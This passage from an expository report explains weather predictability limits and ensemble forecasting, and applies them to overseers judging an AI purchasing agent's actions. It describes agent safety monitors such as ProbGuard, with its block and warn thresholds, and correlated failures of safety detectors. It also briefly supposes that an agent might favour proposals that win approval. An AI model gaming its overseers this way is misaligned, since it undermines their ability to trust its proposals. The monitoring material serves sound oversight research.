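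The other method is a twin experiment. Researchers run a model twice from almost the same starting state and time how long the runs take to become as different as two randomly chosen weather maps from the same season. One run stands in for the real atmosphere, so the other has no model error, only error in its starting state. Twin experiments therefore estimate the intrinsic limit, while scoring real forecasts measures the practical one. The estimate applies to the real atmosphere only if errors grow in the model as they do in real weather.

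### Why the estimates range from 10 days to more than three weeks

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the two-week figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every 5 days in an early model of the global atmosphere. Buizza and Leutbecher list later, shorter estimates of the doubling time: 3 days in 1969, about 2 days in 1982 and as little as 1.5 days in 2002.

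The estimated limit did not shrink as the estimated doubling time for errors fell from 5 days to 1.5. With a 5-day doubling time, errors double 2.8 times in two weeks, so the starting error must be about a seventh of the largest tolerable error. With a 1.5-day doubling time, they double 9.3 times, so the starting error must be about 1/650 of it. Over those decades, observations improved and models began to include smaller, faster motions. The study that found the 1.5-day doubling time even found evidence of skill at about three weeks, after correcting for its model's bias. The doubling time alone is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead anyone can forecast.

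Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate both the practical and intrinsic limits with the model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) used for its daily forecasts. From each of six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016, they ran ten 20-day simulations whose starting states differed by as much as the real uncertainty about the atmosphere. They then repeated the runs with those differences cut to a tenth. With realistic differences, the simulations reached their maximum separation in 10 to 12 days, and the anomaly correlation fell to 0.6 at around day 10. With the smaller differences, they reached maximum separation in 14 to 15 days, and the correlation fell to 0.6 between days 13 and 15.

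ECMWF's model, for example, failed to predict a January 2016 cold spell in northern Europe 15 days ahead. When Zhang and colleagues changed the starting state by a tenth of the usual uncertainty, the model predicted slightly warm weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States, where the weather was actually normal to slightly warm.

To describe the growth, they fitted the equation

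dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε),

where ε is the error as a share of its maximum, a is the growth rate of errors in large weather systems, and b is the rate at which small motions such as thunderstorms add new error. If b were zero, a smaller starting error would always buy more time. With b above zero, the error grows even from a perfect start. Setting the starting error to 10⁻¹⁰ gave almost the same curve as the one-tenth runs. Zhang and colleagues inferred that cutting today's starting error by 20 percent would add about one day to useful forecasts, cutting it by half would add two, and cutting it by 90 percent would add up to five. Further improvements might add only hours or minutes.

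This evidence comes from two short periods. A single pair of runs with a finer American model produced similar error growth but lasted only 10 days. The meteorologists Žagar and Szunyogh raised concerns about the study. In *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) restated the gain as five days at best.

Twin experiments by Falko Judt and Tobias Selz, which Vonich and Hakim summarise, gave somewhat longer limits. Errors levelled off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics. Some of the difference from the 10-day figure comes from how the limit is defined. Forecasts still have some skill at a correlation of 0.6, so they cross that threshold before their errors stop growing.

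Buizza and Leutbecher used ensembles, or sets of simulations, instead of single forecasts, and found even longer horizons of 16 to 23 days for local conditions at a given moment. Close to the limit, a single forecast is worse than the seasonal average because it predicts strong highs and lows in the wrong places. At a correlation of 0.3, the formula above gives it a skill of −0.4. If the forecaster multiplies every predicted departure from the average by 0.3, the skill rises to r², or 0.09. Averaging an ensemble has a similar effect because its members differ and their errors partly cancel.

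They compared 107 ensemble forecasts, made over a year, with the distribution of past weather. The table gives the number of days before the ensemble's advantage became too small to detect, for temperature and west–east wind about 1.5 km above sea level.

| Quantity and region | At one moment | 2-day average | 8-day average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, north of the tropics | 23 | 25 | over 28 |
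| Temperature, south of the tropics | 16.5 | 18 | 25 |
| Temperature, tropics | 22 | 26 | over 28 |
| Wind, north of the tropics | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Wind, south of the tropics | 15.5 | 18 | 20 |
| Wind, tropics | 21.5 | 23 | 26 |

Across all their tests, each extra day of averaging added about half a day to the horizon. These horizons are generous, because an advantage that a statistician can detect across 107 forecasts may be far too small to help someone decide what to do on a particular day.

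The measured horizon also depends on what the forecast is compared with. Buizza and Leutbecher compared the ensemble with the whole distribution of past weather, but compared the single forecast with one past sequence picked at random, which is much easier to beat. This explains why the single forecast had the longer horizon for 500-hPa height south of the tropics, at 21.5 days to the ensemble's 19. North of the tropics, the ensemble's horizon was longer, at 22 days to 17.

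### Starting states found in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim asked how far ahead a model could predict if it started from the best possible state. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. GraphCast takes two weather maps six hours apart, predicts the next one, and repeats this to reach later dates.

From each starting time in 2020, they ran GraphCast forward and compared its predictions with ERA5 at every six-hour step. They then worked backwards through the network to calculate how changing each number in the starting state would affect the total error, adjusted the numbers slightly, and ran the forecast again. They began by fitting the first 2 days, then lengthened the period by 3 days at a time, with dozens of rounds of adjustment at each stage.

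They adjusted 732 starting states, two for each day of the year, to fit the 14 days of weather that followed. Ten days ahead, the error was on average 86 percent lower than in forecasts from the unadjusted states, and the smallest improvement was 77 percent. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted the states to 32 days of weather. In this smaller set, the anomaly correlation for 500-hPa height stayed above 0.6 until day 27.5, and the advantage over ordinary forecasts remained statistically significant until day 33. The error at 15 days was about the same as that of an ordinary GraphCast forecast at 5 days.

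The adjustments were no larger than typical errors in our knowledge of the atmosphere. On average they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather-balloon measurements also suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak, so some of the adjustments probably corrected real errors in ERA5. Vonich and Hakim repeated the procedure for twelve cases with a different reconstruction of past weather and got similar improvements.

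But many of the adjustments seem to have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the altered states to Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model with a different design, the average reduction in its error peaked at 21 percent, four days ahead. The same states cut GraphCast's error by 62 percent at that range. Some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse. The test put the altered states at a slight disadvantage, because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two starting maps and leaves out vertical wind. Their earlier study of a 2021 heatwave had found similar gains in both models, which suggested that model error hardly mattered, but the larger sample does not support that conclusion.

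These results are hindcasts, meaning predictions of weather that has already happened. The procedure chose each starting state using the weather that a forecaster would be trying to predict, and chaos makes such a search easier. If differences double every day, changing the starting state by a thousandth of a unit changes the result ten days later by about one unit, so someone who knows how the forecast went wrong can correct it with a tiny change at the start. A forecaster on the first day cannot tell which of a huge number of equally tiny changes to make.

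Past corrections are little help in correcting a new starting state. Adding the average of all 732 adjustments to every starting state reduced the error by only 1 to 2 percent. The adjustments for temperature, wind and 500-hPa height also lost most of their resemblance to earlier ones within about a day and a half. Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone can find good starting states in real time.

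They make a separate argument against an intrinsic two-week limit. If small-scale errors made the weather unpredictable after two weeks, no starting state should produce a skilful forecast of the real atmosphere at day 27, yet in the 61 cases fitted to 32 days, the forecasts were on average still skilful at that point. A sceptic can reply that a flexible enough search may find a starting state that makes an imperfect model imitate the weather, even if that state is not close to the true one.

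Vonich and Hakim considered whether the inputs they found exploit quirks of the network. They answered that such attacks try to increase a model's error, whereas they reduced it. This isn't very reassuring, since an optimiser can exploit quirks to reduce error too. A stronger reason to trust the result is that they had only 1.6 percent as many numbers to adjust as to match, although successive weather maps are so alike that the real constraint is weaker than this ratio suggests. The best evidence that they found something real about the atmosphere is the modest gain in Pangu-Weather, which is far smaller than the headline result.

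### What AI weather models leave out

The dispute also concerns whether errors grow in GraphCast as they do in the atmosphere. In a twin experiment, Vonich and Hakim found that small differences in GraphCast doubled about once a day, so the model is chaotic. But it lacked the initial burst of much faster growth that physics-based models show when the starting difference is tiny. Selz and George Craig had reported the same about Pangu-Weather in 2023. If the real atmosphere has that burst, an intrinsic limit estimated with such a model will be too long. Vonich and Hakim instead favor the interpretation that small-scale errors only weakly affect large weather patterns, and that the AI models lose little by omitting them.

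*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the missing growth to coarse training data. The ERA5 data leaves out the smallest motions, and developers usually train models to jump 6 to 24 hours at a time. A network can learn the average effect of small, fast motions on large weather patterns without simulating the motions themselves. It therefore avoids the errors that simulating those motions would introduce, which may be a major reason why AI weather models are so accurate.

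They tested the idea on a simple system that Lorenz devised, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, by training networks of the same design on different data. In a network trained on the slow variables alone, at the coarsest time step, errors grew about an eighth as fast as in the true system. A network trained on all the variables at the finest step reproduced the true system's fast error growth, but its errors in forecasting the slow variables, which are the quantities people would care about, were about seven times as large as the first network's.

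They also trained networks to run the weather backwards. A network trained on ERA5 stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Equations of the kind that govern the atmosphere fail almost immediately when run backwards, because reversed friction and mixing amplify tiny errors. The networks' ability to run the weather backwards for days suggests that the coarse data had lost much of the mixing.

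In a full-scale test, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which advance the forecast by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hour at a time. With shorter time steps, tiny errors grew quickly, much as they do in a physics-based model. The useful forecast range also fell, from 9.3 days with the 24-hour version to 2.0 days with the 1-hour version.

The number of times the model is run could instead explain this fall. To predict 7 days ahead, a forecaster runs the 24-hour version 7 times or the 1-hour version 168 times, and each run can add a mistake. *Pangu-Weather* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, had already reported a dramatic loss of accuracy at 168 runs and attributed it to accumulated errors. The developers trained four versions to reach any lead time in as few runs as possible. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) gives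 the same explanation for the fall.

*Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (Kieu, 2024) compared forecasting in many small steps with forecasting in one large step, using a simple network on a coarse global grid. At every lead time beyond 12 hours, a model trained to predict that lead time in one step beat a model that reached it through repeated 1-hour steps. This is consistent with mistakes accumulating over the repeated steps, but also with the coarse-data explanation, because a model trained on long jumps is never trained on the fast changes in between.

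Two other results suggest that the number of steps does not fully explain forecast error. In Lorenz's system, when networks were trained only on the slow variables, their errors still grew slowly at the shortest time step, which required ten times as many steps. In *A Distribution-to-Distribution Neural Probabilistic Forecasting Framework for Dynamical Systems* (2026), a short-step model trained over long runs outperformed a chain of models trained on longer jumps, except at very short lead times. The chain did badly because each model received inputs unlike its training data.

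Extra steps could therefore account for much of the drop from 9.3 to 2.0 days, though probably not for the change in how tiny errors grow. The 1-hour version can also become unstable near the poles, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues could not cleanly separate this instability from error growth that the model had learned from the data. A better test would be to train a 1-hour model to stay accurate over many steps, then measure its useful range and error growth again.

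The practical limit of about 10 days for a single forecast is firm because meteorologists check it against real weather. The intrinsic limit of about two weeks is less certain. Several physics-based models give roughly this figure, but they share assumptions about small-scale motion. The AI models that point to a longer limit may leave out the errors that cause it.

### What an overseer can take from weather forecasting

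The two-week limit does not apply to every kind of weather forecast, so an overseer who hears it should ask what is being forecast. Kieu gives a range of 1 to 2 days for smaller-scale rainfall and 1 to 3 days for the intensity of a mature tropical cyclone. ECMWF, however, has issued seasonal forecasts since 1997 and monthly ones since 2004, and says that skill beyond two weeks is possible "provided care is taken in defining the scales one wants to predict".

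Coarser quantities stay predictable for longer, as the averages in the table show. The work on AI weather models also suggests that predicting a total directly may work better than simulating every event that goes into it. By analogy, the lamp firm's owner might predict the month's spending from earlier months instead of trying to imagine each of the agent's emails. This is only an analogy, and it would fail if the agent started doing something it had never done before.

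The owner can estimate a practical limit by recording predictions and checking them against what happens. A developer could also run something like a twin experiment by starting an agent twice in the same simulated business, changing one word in one email in the second run, and counting the actions until the two sets of purchases no longer resemble each other. The result would depend on the simulator as well as the agent. If the simulated suppliers behaved more regularly than real ones, the experiment would overestimate the horizon. Hassanzadeh and colleagues' findings raise the same concern about GraphCast.

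After a bad year, the owner may find a detail in the supplier's accounts that would have predicted the trouble. As with the hindcasts, this doesn't show that anyone could have picked out that detail on day 3 from all the ones that turned out not to matter.

The intrinsic limit on prediction is harder to estimate for an agent's work than for weather. Meteorologists know the equations that govern the atmosphere and can list the variables a model must track. GraphCast, for example, predicts six quantities at 13 levels of the atmosphere and five more near the ground. Nobody has equations for suppliers, customers and the agent itself, or a complete list of the variables that matter. Without a model good enough to stand in for the real business, an estimate of the limit would be little more than a guess.

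Meteorologists also have far more data than an agent's overseers. GraphCast was trained on 37 years of global weather data, and Buizza and Leutbecher used 500 past simulations to correct the bias in each forecast. Constantly checking their forecasts has helped meteorologists improve. According to Zhang and colleagues, 5-day forecasts of an Atlantic hurricane's track had a smaller average error in 2016 than 2-day forecasts had in 1990. An owner who approves a three-month order every quarter gets only four results a year, and may have switched to a new agent before the fourth arrives.

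Finally, people and agents may react to a forecast, unlike a storm. A supplier who learns that the firm expects to depend on it can raise its prices, and an agent that learns which predictions win approval can favour proposals that lead to those predictions. If the owner orders early because they expect a late delivery, and the lamps then ship on time, nobody can tell from the shipping record whether the forecast was wrong or the precaution worked.

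## Ensemble methods: estimating how uncertain a forecast is and deciding on it

To decide about the glass shades, the lamp firm's owner needs a probability, such as a 10 percent chance that the first crate arrives broken, and some grounds for trusting it. Weather centres have produced such probabilities since the 1990s by running ensembles, and an overseer can apply much the same method to an agent's proposed action.

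### Building an ensemble

A forecaster makes many copies of the best estimate of the present and changes each one slightly, within the range that the observations allow. The forecaster usually varies the model too, because its equations are only approximate, and then runs every copy forward. Meteorologists call each run a member, and AI researchers call it a rollout. The forecast probability of an event is the share of rollouts in which it happens. If the temperature passes some threshold in 10 of 58 rollouts, the probability is 17 percent.

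ECMWF's physics-based ensemble has 50 altered members and an unaltered control run. According to *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), the centre estimates the current atmosphere several times, with different plausible errors in the observations and the model, and uses the differences among these estimates to alter the members' starting states. It also adds changes that grow quickly. During each run, random numbers vary the model's treatment of processes too small for its grid, such as those inside clouds.

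In July 2025 ECMWF began running a machine-learning ensemble of 51 forecasts alongside its physics-based one (ECMWF, 2025). The new ensemble uses the same altered starting states, but random noise injected inside the neural network varies the forecasts during the run. Lang and Magnusson report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that it improved forecasts of conditions above the surface by up to 25 percent.

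For the glass order, a developer would simulate the following months many times. The runs would differ in things the owner doesn't know, such as the supplier's stock and the carrier's delays, and in how the simulated suppliers behave. The agent's next actions would also vary, since it may respond differently to the same broken crate on two occasions.

### Checking the probabilities

Suppose five rollouts have the shades arriving on days 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, and they actually arrive on day 13. The usual score for such a forecast is the continuous ranked probability score:

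score = (average distance from rollouts to outcome) − ½ × (average distance between rollouts).

A lower score is better. The rollouts miss day 13 by 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 days, an average of 3. The average distance between two different rollouts is 2 days, and half of that is 1, so the score is 3 − 1 = 2. Five rollouts that all predicted day 10 would have scored 3. If the shades had arrived on day 10, the spread-out rollouts would have scored 0.2 and the identical ones 0. Expressing uncertainty therefore worsens the score a little when the central prediction is right and improves it by more when that prediction is well off. Too much spread also worsens the score. Rollouts at days 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 would have scored 1 for an arrival on day 10.

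One late crate is weak evidence, so forecasters also check the ensemble over many cases. They divide its spread, measured as a standard deviation, by the typical error of its average prediction. The ratio should be about 1. If the spread is usually 1.6 days and the error is 3.2 days, the ratio is 0.5, which means the rollouts are far too similar.

A rank histogram shows where the outcomes fall among the sorted rollouts. Five rollouts create six slots, counting the two outside their range, and each slot should contain about a sixth of the outcomes. Too many outcomes in both end slots usually mean the ensemble is too narrow, and too many in only one of them suggest it is biased.

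For yes-or-no events, forecasters draw a reliability diagram to check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. They collect all the occasions on which the forecast was 20 percent and check whether the event followed about 20 percent of the time, then do the same for other probabilities. An owner who forecasts the base rate of 20 percent for every supplier will be well calibrated but have no skill, so good calibration alone does not show skill.

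Operational centres still find faults in their ensembles this way. Lang and Magnusson reported that the machine-learning ensemble was too spread out for several quantities, probably because it used changes to the starting conditions that ECMWF had sized for the physics-based model's larger errors. The physics-based ensemble had too much spread in its surface winds, and Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling (2025), in *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*, describe a revision that cut this spread by 15 percent. The probability score for wind then got slightly worse, but most of the loss disappeared once they accounted for the difference between a reading at one weather station and conditions across a whole grid box. Forecasters can therefore misjudge an ensemble if they treat observations as exact.

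ECMWF put new versions of both systems into service on 12 May 2026. It had to upgrade them together because, as ECMWF explains, the old machine-learning ensemble performed worse when it started from the new physics-based system's data. A simulator that an overseer has checked with one version of an agent may likewise need rechecking after the developer updates the agent.

### How ensembles miss

In summer 2023, about 6 percent of observed land temperatures fell outside the range of ECMWF's 50-member ensemble (Risser, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026, *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*). On the hottest days in some regions, even the warmest member was several degrees too cool.

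Even a perfectly calibrated ensemble of 50 members will sometimes miss. The members' forecasts, sorted by value, leave 51 slots where the outcome is equally likely to fall. It will land in one of the two end slots, outside the ensemble's range, 2/51 or 3.9 percent of the time. That would account for perhaps two thirds of the 5.8 percent that Risser and colleagues counted, or about one third if the count covers only temperatures above the range. The rest must come from errors in the ensemble itself. Even with a perfect simulator, an overseer who runs 50 rollouts would be wrong to treat the worst of them as the worst case.

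Adding members to an ensemble reduces the unavoidable misses. In *Huge Ensembles Part II*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) built an ensemble of 7,424 members for each day of that summer. They trained 29 copies of a machine-learning weather model from scratch and ran each from 256 slightly different starting states. To find changes to the starting state that would grow, they added random noise to it, ran the model, shrank the resulting difference and repeated the process. One day's ensemble took 45 minutes on 256 graphics processors.

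The larger ensemble missed only 0.6 percent of the observed temperatures. On average, its most extreme member was about four standard deviations from the mean, compared with about two for an ensemble of 50. In August 2023, Kansas City had dangerous heat and humidity that no member of ECMWF's ensemble had matched ten days ahead. Some members of the larger ensemble did match it, but others showed no heatwave, and nobody could have known in advance which were right.

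The extra members also made the probabilities more precise. For extreme heat near Shreveport, Louisiana, ten days ahead, a 58-member version gave a probability of 17 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.6 to 28 percent. The full ensemble gave 18 percent, with an interval of 17.1 to 18.9. Both intervals cover only the error from running a limited number of rollouts. Mahesh and colleagues point out that extra members do not reduce the uncertainty about the starting state or the model.

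Most of the benefit was in rare events. The overall probability score improved by less than about 5 percent, while a version that counts only cases in which extreme heat occurred improved by about 20 percent. A forecaster can do better on that version by predicting extreme heat too often, but the larger ensemble was about as well calibrated as the smaller one, so overprediction probably doesn't explain the gain.

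An alternative that takes less computation is to fit a curve to a small ensemble and extrapolate to rarer events. Risser and colleagues tried this with 58 members, estimating the temperature that only one rollout in a thousand would exceed. Their 95 percent intervals were 2.7°C wide on average and contained the full ensemble's value in only 91.7 percent of places. Extrapolating from a few dozen rollouts to a one-in-a-thousand disaster would presumably be harder for a business, where harm may come from a different kind of event rather than a more extreme version of the usual one.

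### When to block an action

Suppose the agent proposes a purchase that has some probability p of causing $20,000 of harm. Blocking it would cost $200 in lost savings and staff time. Approving it has an expected cost of p × $20,000, so the owner should block it when

p > $200 / $20,000 = 1 percent.

Economists call this a cost-loss rule. It assumes that blocking prevents the whole harm. If blocking prevents only half, the threshold doubles to 2 percent. The rule also treats a 1 percent chance of losing $20,000 the same as a certain loss of $200, which is unreasonable if losing $20,000 would bankrupt the firm.

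The owner now runs 50 rollouts and sees no harm in any of them. If the true probability of harm is p, the chance of 50 clean rollouts is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which equals 5 percent when p is 5.8 percent. The owner can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the probability is below 5.8 percent, almost six times the threshold. An action with a 2 percent chance of harm, twice the threshold, would still pass this test 36 percent of the time.

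To lower the bound to 1 percent, the owner needs 299 clean rollouts, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. If one rollout ends in harm, the owner needs 473 in total.

The owner may not need 95 percent confidence, because the cost-loss rule uses a best estimate of the probability, which also depends on what the owner knew beforehand. An owner who began by treating every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely would estimate the probability of serious harm as 1/(n + 2) after n clean rollouts. That is 1.9 percent after 50 rollouts and just under 1 percent after 99. If long experience suggests that such purchases cause serious harm once in 1,000 orders, the owner could reasonably approve this one without any rollouts, provided it is like the earlier ones. Rollouts are most useful for unfamiliar actions, but the simulator is also least likely to be right about them.

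### Errors that all the rollouts share

All these bounds are for the simulator, and would apply to the real world only if the simulator produced harm as often as the real world does. How accurately language models can simulate an agent's surroundings is a separate question.

The large weather ensemble has this problem. A perfectly calibrated ensemble of 7,424 members would miss 2 outcomes in 7,425, or 0.03 percent. This one missed 0.6 percent, about twenty times as many, so its limited size explains almost none of the misses. Its 29 models have the same design and training data, and none receives direct information about the state of the land surface, such as how dry the soil is. Adding members would not correct a fault that they all have.

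Lin, Chien and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer example in *Extremes on Rewind*. They used an AI model to generate 1,000 weather sequences, each 66 hours long, that all had to end in the record 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. The region had actually warmed rapidly over those days, but all 1,000 sequences began too warm and then stayed roughly level. Someone who estimated probabilities by counting sequences would have concluded that such a heatwave never builds up quickly. Lin and colleagues had not adapted the model to this task and expected some physical inconsistencies.

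For the lamp firm, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the simulator leaves out something important, such as suppliers going bankrupt, and that the purchase would then have a 20 percent chance of causing the harm. This possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 percent to the probability of harm, which is twice the threshold for blocking, and it would stay at 2 percent however many clean rollouts the simulator produced.

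Using several different simulators helps if their faults differ. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) used four language models to forecast whether a chatbot's unfinished reply would become harmful. They had each model write four continuations, scored all 16 for harmfulness and averaged the scores. They then trained a smaller model to predict that average from the unfinished text, which avoids generating 16 continuations during a live conversation.

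This model flagged 92.6 percent of 813 harmful replies by the end of the sentence where the harm began. A comparable model, trained to spot the point where a reply has already become harmful, flagged 89.9 percent. The harm began in the first sentence in 91 percent of cases, so the test covers only very short forecasts. It also covers only text, with no suppliers or customers who might react.

Overseers can make a similar mistake when they combine safety checks. Two detectors that each miss 1 percent of personal data leaks will both miss the same leak 0.01 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but 1 percent of the time, a hundred times more often, if they fail on the same cases. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate upper bounds on the probability that an agent breaks a rule. These bounds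 hold however the checks' errors are correlated, though they still depend on the error rate someone has entered for each check. They report that their method balanced security and usefulness better than earlier methods on standard tests of agents.

### Calculating an agent's risk while it works

An overseer can sometimes calculate the probability of harm directly instead of counting rollouts. This requires a finite list of situations and the probability of moving from each to the others. Suppose an agent leaves a lit stove unattended, and at each step there is a 10 percent chance that a fire starts and a 40 percent chance that the agent returns and turns the stove off. The probability that a fire starts before the agent returns is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20 percent. Software for probabilistic model checking does this calculation for much longer lists of situations.

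*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to agents as they work, using a system first released as Pro2Guard. An expert chooses the facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. The system records the agent doing similar tasks, counts how often the agent moves from one combination of facts to another, and turns the counts into probabilities. During a new task, a monitor looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe, given its current situation, and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold.

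The monitor was tested on simulated household tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. The probabilities came from 30 recorded runs of each task. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to the agent's instructions and let it continue.

| Intervention | Minimum chance of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
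| Stop | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest stopping rule prevented most of the harm, but it also prevented most of the work. Warning the agent led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping it at the 50 percent threshold. This fits the cost-loss rule, since a warning disrupts the work much less than a halt and is therefore worth giving at a lower probability of harm.

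Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on a driving simulator, whose software does not use a language model. When the monitor was set to raise an alarm if the chance of staying safe fell below 30 percent, it raised no false alarms and warned of violations 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead. At 70 percent, the longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. Such an alarm isn't necessarily a forecasting error, because an action with a 40 percent chance of disaster usually ends safely, but it still interrupts the driving. The owner's 1 percent rule would require a 99 percent chance of staying safe, which is much stricter than any setting in these tests.

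The system can come with a statistical guarantee if it has enough data. Wang and colleagues calculate that the driving tests would need 185 to 1,016 recorded runs to ensure, with 95 percent confidence, that the estimated probability is within 10 percentage points of the true one, but they used 30. Even with the guarantee, a margin of 10 points is too wide for a decision that depends on whether a risk is above 1 percent. The guarantee also doesn't cover an expert's failure to list a fact that matters. If the risk of fire depends on how much water is in the pot and the table leaves this out, more recordings will make the estimate more precise but won't show how the risk changes with the amount of water.

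Work of this kind on agents is still uncommon. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that only one of its included studies, ProbGuard, treated safety as a matter of probability, and observed that current monitors simply allow or block actions. It also mentions AgentGuard, which was not among the included studies and learns its table while the agent is running. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a tool that checks a language model's choices against a complete description of its environment. The tool requires the model to always give the same answer to the same prompt and to decide without remembering earlier steps, and neither condition suits an agent that, for example, negotiates with suppliers by email for a month.

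### Forecasting again after each step

Forecasters can update their forecasts regularly instead of relying on a single long one. ECMWF runs its machine-learning ensemble out to 15 days and restarts it from new observations every six hours. In the Kansas City case, the range of predicted heat narrowed as the date approached. An overseer can similarly forecast a short way ahead, let the agent act, observe the result and forecast again. As with frequent steering, errors then have little time to grow.

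This only helps if the owner can still use the new information. In the $20,000 example, suppose the owner can cancel the purchase within a week for $300, and any problem will be visible by then. The firm can then lose at most $300, and the threshold for blocking rises from 1 percent to $200/$300, or 67 percent. Three clean rollouts are enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the probability of a problem is below the new threshold, compared with 299 for the old one.

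If one problem in ten goes unnoticed until the week ends, the average loss from a problem is 0.9 × $300 + 0.1 × $20,000 = $2,270, and the threshold falls to 8.8 percent. The threshold depends heavily on how reliably someone notices problems, so an owner may gain more from inspecting deliveries promptly than from improving the forecast.

Forecasts that are too short can also miss harm that builds up slowly. Wang and colleagues give the example of a household agent whose safety rule allows it at most 10 minutes out of the kitchen with the stove lit. If the agent needs 3 minutes to get back, it must be warned by minute 7, but a monitor that forecasts only one minute ahead won't warn it until minute 9. Each forecast therefore has to extend past the last moment when someone can prevent the harm, even if the overseer makes a new forecast every few seconds.

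The glass supplier's three-month minimum removes most of the benefit of forecasting again, so the owner might pay extra for a smaller first order. Suppose the shades have a 10 percent chance of being faulty, and a faulty three-month order would lose $6,000. A one-month trial costs $150 extra and would lose $2,000 if the shades are faulty. The expected cost is $600 for the full order and $150 + 0.1 × $2,000 = $350 for the trial. But this assumes that the old supplier's discount is still available after the trial and that faulty shades crack within the month. If they take six months to crack, the owner will have placed the larger orders by then, and the trial will have added $150 to the loss.

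## Forecasting records: how accuracy in human affairs falls with time

Whether the glass supplier keeps its promises, whether customers accept slower delivery and whether a government taxes imported glass all depend on what people do. Researchers have records of the probabilities forecasters gave for some questions of this kind, sometimes decades before the answer was known.

Researchers usually score these records with the Brier score, the same squared gap used earlier to score the lamp firm's forecasts of late deliveries. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so a forecaster who had put the chance at 71 percent scores (0.71 − 1)² = 0.084, and one who had said 51 percent scores 0.24. Iran had not declared a weapon by 2022, so a forecast of 52 percent scores 0.27 and one of 46 percent scores 0.21.

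### Twenty-five-year forecasts of slow changes

The first figure in each pair is the average 25-year forecast by specialists in nuclear proliferation, and the second is the average by well-educated generalists. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected these forecasts in 1988 and 1997 as a sideline to a larger project, and the last of them came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

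In 1988, 13 people, including four specialists, estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people, including 11 specialists, did the same for a slightly different list. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes, a subject on which nine of them counted as specialists. Everyone spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points. As a result, 65 percent of all answers were zero.

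The table gives average Brier scores. The base-rate forecast assigns every case the same probability, the frequency with which the event turned out to happen. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance, so this is a demanding comparison.

| Subject | Years ahead | Share that happened | Base-rate forecast | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
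| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists' skill was about 1 − 0.03/0.09 = 0.67 at ten years and 0.5 at 25, while the generalists' was about 0.33 and 0.2. On borders, both groups' skill was about 0.36 at ten years and 0.12 at 25. These figures are rough because the published scores are rounded. The five-year result on nuclear weapons depends on a single event, because Pakistan was the only candidate to declare nuclear weapons within five years of either survey.

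In a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues use a different measure: how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the change happened than to one where it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The proliferation specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75. Two slow-moving subjects can therefore lose predictability at quite different rates. Tetlock and colleagues accept the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that building a bomb takes a few well-defined things, whereas borders change for many reasons that differ from case to case.

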